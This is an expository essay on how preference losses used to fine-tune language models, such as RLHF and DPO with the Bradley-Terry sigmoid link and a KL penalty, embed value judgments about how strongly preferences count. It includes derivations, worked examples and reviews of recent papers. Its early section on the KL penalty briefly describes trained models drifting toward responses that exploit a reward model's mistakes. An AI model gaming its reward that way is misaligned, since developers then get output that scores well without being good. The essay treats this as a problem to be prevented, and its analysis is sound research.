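# The hidden normative assumptions in loss functions chosen for numerical convenience

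## What a preference loss is and where values enter it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. In much of this second stage, a person, or sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A preference loss is a function that turns the records of these choices into a single number, which the training software lowers step by step by changing the model's weights.

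The two most relevant methods for this stage are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to score highly. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods use a sigmoid, a logarithm, and a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. Developers usually choose these parts for computational reasons, but each one also builds in an assumption about what matters to people and how much, which is easy to miss when the formula looks like routine statistics.

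### From one comparison to a loss

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A is careful, gives the main caveat and admits what is uncertain. Answer B is shorter and omits the caveat. A labeller picks A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses a similar pair to show how little information a single preference record contains. We can't tell from this choice how much the labeller cared about caution or brevity, or how the same person would judge two longer answers. The feedback is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the answers without measuring how much better one is than the other.

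A preference loss infers the size of the difference between two scores from how often labellers pick each option. Suppose 75 of 100 labellers pick A over B. The odds in favour of A are the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B, here 3. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. Log-odds are zero at an even split, change sign when A and B swap places, and have no upper or lower limit, so they behave like a difference between two scores.

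The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, treats them as exactly that. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the chance that a labeller picks A depends only on the reward gap $\Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the logit is its inverse. A 75% share therefore means a reward gap of 1.10, and a 90% share a gap of 2.20. Any increasing function that turns a reward gap into a choice probability is a link function, and the sigmoid is one of many. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), likewise states that the difference in rewards "represents the log odds" that a labeller will prefer one response to the other.

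A newly built reward model has the gaps wrong, and the log loss measures how wrong. For each record it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If $\Delta$ now runs from the chosen answer to the rejected one, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

At a gap of 1.10 in favour of A, the loss is 0.29 for each record of a labeller picking A and 1.39 for each record of one picking B. The average over the 100 labellers is 0.56, the lowest average for any gap. The slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.75$, which is zero only where the predicted probability equals the observed share.

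Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the result of this calculation, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. The InstructGPT team chose one by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With a reward model in place, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Unchecked, this tends to end in a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore penalise departure from a frozen earlier model, the reference model. Their usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Fix one prompt, so that the $x$ can drop out of the notation. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that the reference model gives to it. Then

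$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows large when the trained model favours answers to which the reference model gave almost no probability. For each prompt, RLHF then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

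where $\beta$ is the regularisation strength, the price of departure.

The painkiller question shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A and B with equal probability, the rewards are 1.10 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Matching the reference model yields an average reward of 0.55 with no penalty. Always giving A yields a reward of 1.10 minus a penalty of 0.69, or 0.41, which is worse than matching the reference. The best mixture gives A 75% of the time and yields 0.69 after the penalty.

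Zhao proves the general case in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the log ratio vary from answer to answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

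where $Z$ is whatever total makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. The best model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. A very large $\beta$ leaves the reference model almost untouched, while a $\beta$ near zero moves nearly all the probability to the top-scoring answer. A constant added to every reward for a prompt disappears into $Z$, so the InstructGPT team's choice of zero point does not affect which model is best.

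### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this formula backwards. If a model is the best one for some reward, then the model reveals the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. Put that gap into the log loss, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ standing where $\pi^*$ stood, and the result is the DPO loss for one record, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

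$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Zhao regroups the square bracket as the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, from the reference model to the trained model. When training starts from the reference model, the bracket is at first zero for every pair, so the loss on each record is 0.69, whichever answer the reference model gave the higher probability.

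In the painkiller example, the labellers split three to one in favour of A. With $\beta$ at 1, the average loss is lowest when training has tripled the odds of A against B. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the same split, training has to multiply those odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, to reach the lowest average loss.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is one half at the start, one quarter when the gap $\Delta$ is 1.10, and below one hundredth when the gap is 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

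### What convenience means

Rafailov and colleagues argue for DPO on practical grounds. They call RLHF "complex and often unstable" and offer "a simple classification loss" in its place. Their derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which they describe as "a popular choice" for modeling preferences. These are good engineering reasons, but none of them concerns how people choose.

The convenience is real, and some of it shows up in the slopes. For a single record, the slope of the log loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, the predicted probability minus the outcome. If the model has a pair badly wrong, with a gap of −5, the slope is about −0.99 and training corrects it hard. Squared error on the same probability would have a slope of about −0.013 at that point, so training would hardly move on exactly the records it had most wrong. The log loss is also convex in the gap, meaning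 that it curves upward everywhere and has no false minima. (It is convex only in the gap. In the weights of a neural network it is not, so the guarantee is worth less in practice than on paper.)

The KL penalty gives the best model a simple closed form. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) covers a much wider class of penalties, the f-divergences. With these penalties, the formula for the best model includes a constant for each prompt, which sits inside a nonlinear function and has to be solved for. Under KL, that constant becomes an ordinary rescaling factor. The unknown constant cancels out of the reward gap for the whole class, which is what makes DPO possible, so KL is the easiest of many workable choices.

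The parts also fit each other, for a reason that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, trace to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of proper losses. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The log loss is proper, and its lowest expected value at a true probability $p$, with the sign reversed, is

$$\phi(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

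The slope of $\phi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and inverting the log-odds gives the sigmoid. The convex conjugate of $\phi$, a standard transform that rewrites a convex function in terms of its slopes, is $\log(1+e^z)$, which is the preference loss above with $z = -\Delta$. The KL divergence between two probabilities is the height of $\phi$ at one above the tangent to $\phi$ at the other, which makes it an example of a Bregman divergence. Because all of these come from $\phi$, a developer who starts from the log loss already has the sigmoid and the KL penalty available. Squared error is also proper but generates a different set of functions, so properness alone does not determine the choice of the logarithm. Zhou and colleagues argue that a loss need not commit its user to any one model of choice.

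### Two precedents

Economists derive the sigmoid differently. In a random utility model, a person assigns a utility to each option, a random disturbance is added to each utility, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the sigmoid link corresponds to disturbances with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape that statisticians use for extreme values. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve, which has a short formula. Normally distributed disturbances lead to an integral with no elementary formula, and when there are many options, the integral has many dimensions.

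The economist Daniel McFadden's logit model assumes Gumbel-distributed noise. Kallus cites McFadden's 1974 work as part of the econometric literature on discrete choice. The model's choice probabilities are simple ratios of exponentials however many options there are. This makes the model tractable, but it doesn't establish that he adopted it for that reason.

There is better evidence of motive for Carl Friedrich Gauss. According to *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination* (2009), in 1809 Gauss lacked a justification for minimising squared errors and hinted that convenience was the only reason to do it. *The Method of Least Squares*, an annotated list of the primary sources, nevertheless describes two justifications he gave. The 1809 argument assumes that the arithmetic mean of several observations is the most probable value. The bell-shaped law of errors follows from that assumption,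 and least squares follows from the law. The 1823 argument assumes that the importance of an error grows as its square. Critics accused Gauss of begging the question.

The 1809 assumption about how errors are distributed and the 1823 assumption about how much an error matters both lead to least squares. A user of the method could be wrong about either one while being right about the other.

### When a description becomes a valuation

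The sigmoid has the same two roles. As a description, it is a hypothesis about choice frequencies, and evidence can count against it. If people's choices follow some other curve, the loss is misspecified, which is an ordinary empirical mistake. Kallus warns that this can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the model trained on them.

Here, a normative assumption is one about what ought to count and for how much. Records of choices alone are not enough to settle it. (Zhou and colleagues use "normative" more broadly, for any theory that derives a method from first principles.) The link function becomes a normative assumption in the narrower sense when developers maximise the fitted score.

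Suppose that labellers split 90-10 on one prompt and 75-25 on two others. With a sigmoid link, the reward gap between the two answers is 2.20 on the first prompt, exactly twice the 1.10 on each of the others. RLHF maximises average reward across prompts. So, leaving the penalty aside, a model that cannot improve everywhere scores the same for switching to the better answer on the first prompt as for switching on both of the others. With a link linear in probability, the ratio would be 40 to 25, or 1.6, and switching on the two 75-25 prompts would score higher. The choice of link therefore determines how much one group's satisfaction counts against another's, even when the labels are the same.

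Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so a developer can undo the doubling by adjusting $\beta$, but no choice of $\beta$ turns a ratio of 2 into a ratio of 1.6.

Any link that treats two answers symmetrically puts A ahead of B when more than half of the labellers pick A, so the choice among such links affects only the size of the gap. That size starts to matter when training has to give up one thing to get another.

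Rafailov and colleagues write that developers might want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Preference training is supposed to make the model select the correct answer. Yet if labellers split evenly between the correct answer and the misconception, the fitted reward gap is zero and the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, so a model that asserted the misconception half the time would go on doing so. Labellers who check facts would presumably favour the correct answer, but that preference comes from their diligence and not from the formula.

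Halpern and colleagues object to treating Bradley-Terry fitting purely as estimation. They argue that when annotators disagree, fitting one reward reconciles conflicting judgments, and that the estimation view treats this reconciliation as "a technical detail". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that this kind of reward learning can behave like "a hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. The survey adds that DPO inherits the problem because it replaces the reward model without adding any theory of whose preferences count.

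Zhao replies that the Bradley-Terry model is not a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic, and that it is useful because it gives a simple loss. Zhao is right that a developer has to believe very little to use the model. But the two-to-one exchange rate remains, because it follows from maximising the score, whatever anyone believes.

The objection loses force where labellers share a standard and differ only through slips of attention. Which answer is better by that standard is then a matter of fact, and the link function models those slips more or less accurately. It is hard to tell from the data how often this happens. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which could be due to carelessness, real disagreement, or both.

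### The questions a loss settles

Anyone who adopts a standard preference loss takes a position on at least six questions, usually without having considered them. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model processes and generates.

| Question | Part that settles it | Standard answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How strong is a preference? | Sigmoid link | As strong as its log-odds, so 90-10 is worth twice 75-25 |
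| When has the model done enough? | Log loss | Never entirely, though the pull fades as the gap grows |
| What does an even split mean? | Link at a gap of zero | Equal reward, so the reference model's odds stand |
| Which tokens count? | Sum of token log-probabilities in DPO | All of them, added up, so longer answers have more terms |
| Which prompts count? | Average over records | Each in proportion to the comparisons it contributes |
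| Which people count? | One reward for everybody | Each in proportion to the judgments they supply |

Developers sometimes disclose choices of this kind, which lets readers disagree with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that the InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

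The weighting of prompts in the same paper is harder to spot. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The loss divides by the number of pairs, so every prompt counts equally. Had the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and averaged over them, a prompt with nine answers would have carried six times the weight of a prompt with four. Equal weight is probably the more sensible rule. But the team's stated reasons for keeping a prompt's comparisons together are that the reward model otherwise overfitted and that grouping needs less computation, not that prompts ought to count equally.

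## The sigmoid link: turning choice frequencies into reward gaps

If a labeller picks A over B three times out of four, the result is a frequency, but a reward gap is supposed to be an amount. Converting one into the other requires an explanation of why the labeller picked B the other time, and using the sigmoid means adopting a fairly specific one.

### Noise and the shape of the link

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an early version of the random utility model, in which a person's impression of each option is a fixed value plus a random disturbance. Write the impression of answer A as $u_A + X_A$ and that of B as $u_B + X_B$. The person picks A whenever $X_B - X_A$ is smaller than $u_A - u_B$. So if $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $X_B - X_A$,

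$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F(u_A - u_B)$$

The link function is therefore the distribution of the noise, so anyone who chooses a link is making a claim about how people's judgments vary at random.

Thurstone's usual assumption was independent normal disturbances, which give the cumulative normal curve, or probit link. The sigmoid, as mentioned earlier, comes from Gumbel disturbances. Their cumulative distribution is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, which keeps the derivation short. Let $\Delta = u_A - u_B$. If A's disturbance is $t$, then A wins when B's is below $t + \Delta$. Averaging over $t$ and substituting $s = e^{-t}$,

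$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\,e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

A linear link, on which the choice probability rises in a straight line until it hits 0 or 1, corresponds to a uniformly distributed error. (No two independent disturbances with the same distribution have a uniform difference, so this error has to arise in the act of comparing and not in the separate impressions.)

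Thurstone was not strongly committed to the normal distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him suggesting that researchers try triangular and other distributions, and saying that he kept the normal because its scales agreed closely with the data. The Gumbel distribution was little known at the time and became prominent in statistics only from 1928. Yellott wonders whether Thurstone would have chosen the normal if he had reasoned from a principle about choice instead.

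### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce arrived at the sigmoid in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom states that the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer. For any set $S$ that contains both,

$$\frac{P_S(A)}{P_S(B)} = \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)}$$

It follows that every option has a positive weight, and that people choose each option in proportion to its weight. The logarithm of the weight serves as the reward, and with two options the result is the Bradley-Terry model.

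This is a strong condition. In the painkiller example, labellers picked the careful answer A over the brief answer B 75% of the time, so A has weight 3 and B has weight 1. If we add A′, a light paraphrase of A that also has weight 3, the axiom implies that B's share falls from 25% to one in seven, about 14%. But labellers who like brevity a quarter of the time would presumably keep choosing B at that rate and split the rest between A and A′, which the axiom rules out.

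Yellott derives the same axiom from a much milder premise. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then several identical copies of each, it seems fair to expect the total probability of choosing coffee to stay the same. If the disturbances are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise has this property, and Gumbel noise implies the whole axiom, including the odd prediction about A′. That prediction seems to come from assuming independence. A labeller's impressions of an answer and its paraphrase should rise and fall together, but the model draws them independently.

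*The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derives the same formula from several conditions on choice. Two of these are that relabelling the options makes no difference and that changing the value of one option doesn't affect the relative odds of choosing two others. Breitmoser reviews the behavioural evidence and finds that people seem to violate both in typical experiments.

Preference losses mostly use pairs, and for pairs the axiom means that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A beats C by 9 to 1. The axiom also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but so does any other increasing link with a single reward per answer.

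Pairwise choices are not enough to identify the noise behind a sigmoid. According to Yellott, some unappealing distributions other than the Gumbel also produce a sigmoid for pairs, and only choices among three options rule them out. For noise distributions in general, three options are not always enough. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that for any number of options, there are two different kinds of noise that make identical predictions for choices among up to that many options but different predictions when one more is added.

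### The same votes on three scales

The unit of a reward gap is arbitrary, so the fair way to compare links is to fix one point. Set the gap implied by a 75% choice rate to 1 on each of them. The other rates then imply these gaps:

| Share choosing A | Sigmoid | Probit | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
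| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The choice of link hardly matters for choice frequencies below 75%, but it matters a great deal above 90%, where the trade-off between prompts becomes starker. One prompt with a 99-1 split outweighs three with a 75-25 split under the sigmoid and the probit, but not under the linear link. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.1 units to the reward gap under the sigmoid and almost nothing under the linear link, where no gap can exceed 2.

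Data on one pair cannot show which link is right, because each link can fit any rate between 0 and 1 exactly with some reward gap. Testing them requires a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the sigmoid predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, the probit 91.1%, and the linear link 100%. A few labellers picking C over A would rule out the linear link. Separating the other two at two standard errors would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C, even if the first two rates were known exactly. Luce published a table of such predictions, and Yellott describes the sigmoid and probit sets as "virtually identical".

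Longer chains make the two links easier to distinguish. After four steps of 75%, the sigmoid predicts about 12 dissenters per thousand and the probit 3 or 4, a difference that several hundred comparisons would detect. The link is therefore testable in principle, but the test needs five answers to one prompt and hundreds of judgments of the same pair. Few developers would pay for that when they could label new prompts instead. The test also assumes that the noise is the same at every step of the chain.

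### Near-unanimous preferences

The top of the table is also where fitted models are least stable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study a dataset that compares A with C and C with B but never A with B. For a link $g$, the model has to fill in the missing rate by adding gaps:

$$p_{AB} = g\big(g^{-1}(p_{AC}) + g^{-1}(p_{CB})\big)$$

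The link is almost flat near rates of 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a rate there corresponds to a large change in the gap. If adding the other gap brings the sum back to the steep middle of the curve, the predicted rate also changes a lot. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this amplification has no upper limit for smooth links of the usual shape.

In the paper's example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two training runs fit the first rate slightly differently, at 0.9999 and 0.9801. With the sigmoid, the predicted rate for A over B is 0.995 in the first run and 0.50 in the second. (The paper gives 0.96 for the first figure, which looks like an arithmetic slip and doesn't affect the argument.) The probit is similarly unstable, giving 0.95 and 0.50. The linear link gives 0.52 and 0.50, because an error of two percentage points in the fitted rate shifts the prediction by only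 two percentage points. However, a linear link can't represent long chains of clear preferences.

Xu and Kankanhalli then checked whether a trained language model behaves this way. They ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with synthetic preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of records, and no record compared the first with the third. The researchers varied the rate at which the second beat the third from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Under the sigmoid, raising that rate from 1% to 5% should lift the first animal's rate against the third from 50% to 84%. They queried each trained model 200 times, and the measured rate did swing from near 0 to near 1 over small changes in the data. Some swings happened outside the predicted region, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties.

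They conclude that developers must choose between representing dominant preferences faithfully and having a robust model, and suggest that faithful fitting may suit a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. They also find that models of full rankings of three or more options are less sensitive. That comparison is a bit uneven, because any one ranking out of many has a small probability to begin with.

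Developers plausibly care most about near-unanimous preferences, such as not helping with a poisoning. For these preferences, the reward gap depends on a few dissenting labels, the choice of curve, and how long training ran.

### What a fit recovers when the model is wrong

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a developer gets from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a dataset for which the model is false.

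They start from the records and leave psychology aside. For one prompt, let $P(y, y')$ be the probability that a record has $y$ as the chosen answer and $y'$ as the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when the odds $P(y,y')/P(y',y)$ can be written as $h(y)/h(y')$ for some positive function $h$. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen answer from a distribution $p_+$ and, independently, the rejected answer from another distribution $p_-$. Then

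$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = e^{r(y)-r(y')}, \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

Conversely, any set of choice rates that fits the Bradley-Terry model could have come from a process like this.

So the sigmoid can be exactly right without Gumbel noise, the Luce axiom, or anyone making a choice. A developer who pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one satisfies the condition by construction. But the reward then measures how much more common an answer is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. An answer four times as common among the chosen ones scores 1.39 whether people want it badly or barely notice it, so a perfect statistical fit is no evidence that the reward measures value.

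The condition can also fail in familiar cases, such as when a developer makes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, so the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign that the model may be wrong for the data. They add that formally testing for independence may be difficult with high-dimensional data.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the average log loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between the true choice rates and the fitted ones. The fit is therefore a KL projection, the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates by that weighted average. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the dataset, regardless of which option wins.

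Those weights matter more than they may seem to. Imagine labellers who always see which answer is better but slip a quarter of the time, however far apart the answers are. With A better than B and B better than C, all three true rates are 75%. No Bradley-Terry model fits that, since 75% twice in a chain requires 90%. The compromise depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare:

| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted rate, A over B and B over C | Fitted rate, A over C | Gap between A and C |
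| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth as many | 74% | 89% | 2.05 |
| Equally many | 68% | 82% | 1.51 |
| Ten times as many | 64% | 76% | 1.16 |

The labellers and their judgments are the same in every row, yet the gap varies by a factor of nearly two. In a correctly specified model, the sampling of pairs affects only how fast the estimate converges, but when the model is misspecified, it also affects the value the estimate converges to.

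More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic comparisons, once with choice rates that follow a Bradley-Terry model and once with rates perturbed so that no Bradley-Terry model fits. As the number of records rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the Bradley-Terry rates, and from 10.2 to 6.6 with the perturbed rates. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, but only because the researchers had designed the perturbation not to change that target.

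### Leaving the link unknown

A developer who doubts the link could try to learn it from the data along with everything else. Kallus develops this idea for language models, drawing on several decades of econometrics.

Let $t$ be the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss, which is the change in the log-odds of one answer against another relative to the reference model. DPO assumes that the probability of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(\beta t)$. Kallus assumes only that it is $\Psi(t)$ for some unspecified increasing function $\Psi$. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both answers affect the choice only through $t$. The aim is to find the model with the highest average reward within a fixed KL budget. Doubling every reward doesn't change which model that is, so the data only need to determine the ratios between reward gaps.

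It isn't obvious that they can, because stretching all the gaps by some increasing function $m$ and bending the link to compensate would give the same choice probabilities. But gaps add along a chain, which prevents this. If both the original and the stretched gaps add up, then $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions with that property are multiplications by a constant. The argument requires at least three possible answers per prompt, with all three pairs open to comparison, and enough variety that gaps of every size occur. It generalizes the earlier chain test.

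Kallus proposes three training methods:

- PSPO fits the best increasing curve to the choices for each candidate model, and keeps the model whose curve fits best. It converges to the right answer, but with no guarantee of how quickly, and its loss surface is rough.
- OSPO estimates the choice rate at each value of $t$ by smoothing over nearby records, then trains the model with that estimate in place of the sigmoid. Errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the result. The method can't distinguish a reward from its negative, so the developer has to check the sign afterwards against the labels.
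- RSPO uses pairs of comparisons. If the first-listed answer won in one record and lost in another, then $t$ should be higher in the record where it won. Only the order of the $t$ values matters, so the link drops out.

The guarantees differ a lot in strength. In one case that Kallus works out, for a fairly rich class of models, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, ignoring logarithms, so halving the bound takes 16 times the data with OSPO and about 4,000 times with RSPO. The practical version of RSPO also still partly relies on the sigmoid. It minimises $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$ over pairs of records, where $s_i$ is the value of $t$ for record $i$ with the chosen answer first. This is the DPO loss applied to the sum of two records' values, and the RSPO theorem doesn't cover it.

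To test the methods, Kallus generated choices from an average of two sigmoids, one shifted left by $s$ and the other shifted right by $s$, as though half the labellers leaned towards the first answer shown and half towards the second. At $s = 0$ this is an ordinary sigmoid, and the answer with the higher reward was chosen 98% of the time when the reward gap was 1. At $s = 1.5$ the curve is nearly flat in the middle, and the same gap produced a rate of only 56%, while a gap of 2 produced 94%. Kallus did 1,000 runs at each setting, each with 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions. At $s = 0$, all the methods did well. As $s$ grew, DPO and RSPO got worse, though RSPO still did well for small shifts. PSPO scored lower but stayed roughly level, and OSPO was best throughout.

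The language-model test was much smaller. Kallus took Qwen3-0.6B, sampled two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and had a separate reward model score them. The shifted sigmoids then turned the score differences into simulated choices. Training ran for 25 optimiser updates, using about 400 of the comparisons, with four repetitions and 64 prompts for evaluation. DPO again deteriorated as the link moved away from the sigmoid, and the other methods held up better. This time RSPO was the steadiest, while PSPO and OSPO were noisy and needed 5% of the ordinary sigmoid mixed in to keep their gradients from vanishing. Kallus recommends reading the results qualitatively, which seems right. They show that a badly wrong link can hurt DPO, but because no people took part, they can't show how wrong the sigmoid is for human choices.

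### Using only the sign

Another approach uses only the sign of the reward gap, not its size. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) nudge the model's weights in a random direction, generate behaviour from the old and new versions, and ask which is better. If most answers favour the new version, the algorithm steps in that direction. Otherwise, it steps in the opposite direction. The link must be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero, but the algorithm never uses the link's formula.

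They tested this on simulated robots, not on language models, with artificial judges whose choices followed either a sigmoid or a linear link. These are the average returns of the final policies, where higher is better:

| Method | Link it assumes | HalfCheetah, sigmoid judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, sigmoid judge | Hopper, linear judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online DPO | Sigmoid | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
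| ZPG | Sigmoid | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | None | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | None | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG, an earlier algorithm by the same two researchers, inverts the sigmoid to recover the size of each gap. It wins narrowly when the judge follows a sigmoid and loses when the judge doesn't. Zhang and Ying attribute the drop to the mismatched link. The mismatch is probably part of the cause, but the evolution strategy, which assumes no link, lost 22% of its return on Hopper when the judge changed, so the linear judge may also have been harder to learn from in that environment.

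The link also comes back in through the voting. Suppose a change to a model improves 70% of its answers by 1 unit and worsens the other 30% by 3, so that the average falls by 0.2. Judges who compare single answers and follow the sigmoid will choose the changed model 52.6% of the time, so the majority approves it. Judges with a linear link wide enough to cover these gaps will choose it less than half the time and turn it down. Zhang and Ying's theory deals with this by having the judge compare large batches by their average quality. For a human judge, that means deciding how a few bad answers weigh against many slightly better ones. The value judgment has then moved from the loss to the labeller, which may well be a better place for it, but it is still there. (The robot experiments used single comparisons, in environments with little randomness.)

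### One link for every prompt

All of these methods assume that the same curve relates reward gaps to choices for all prompts and answers. In random-utility terms, they assume that the noise has the same distribution in every comparison. Kallus allows an arbitrary link but requires it to be the same for all comparisons, because otherwise the size of a gap on one prompt could not be compared with the size of a gap on another.

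Labelling work gives good reason to doubt this. A labeller can tell at a glance that an answer is rambling, but checking a claim about a drug interaction might take twenty minutes. Suppose labellers care equally about the two faults, so the true reward gap is 1 for each, but their choice sharpness (how steeply the probability of picking the better answer rises with the gap) is 2 for rambling and 1 for inaccuracy. With sigmoid noise, they will pick the more concise answer 88% of the time and the more accurate one 73% of the time. Any method that uses the same link for both comparisons will assign a larger gap to concision, and the sigmoid will make it exactly twice as large. Learning the link from data doesn't correct this, because the error comes from using one curve for both kinds of comparison.

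Some reward models let the noise vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that assigns each answer a probability distribution over a fixed list of ratings. The chance of choosing an answer is then the chance that its rating is higher than the other answer's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every answer has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. But its basic loss depends only on the order of the ratings, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10 would leave it unchanged. The spacing between ratings, which settles trade-offs, therefore comes from the numbering rather than from people's choices.

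Kallus also considers the case where the noise can depend on the prompt and the answers in any way, as long as the better answer wins more than half the time. Econometricians have studied this case since the 1970s. Outside simple linear models, the choices generally determine only which answer in each pair is better. Kallus points out that training on this information alone still aligns a model with some reward that ranks each pair correctly, which is worth having. But many rewards do so, and they lead to different models. To choose among them, a developer needs either the common-noise assumption or other information, such as how much people would pay to get the answer they prefer.

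## Whether choice frequency measures how much a difference matters

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a spelling mistake, and a second version corrects it. Nearly every labeller who compares the two will pick the corrected version. Now suppose another answer recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and a second version gives the safe dose. Labellers who know the safe dose will pick the second version just as reliably. If each correction wins 99% of its comparisons, the sigmoid gives both a reward gap of 4.6, so a model that can make only one of them gains the same reward from either.

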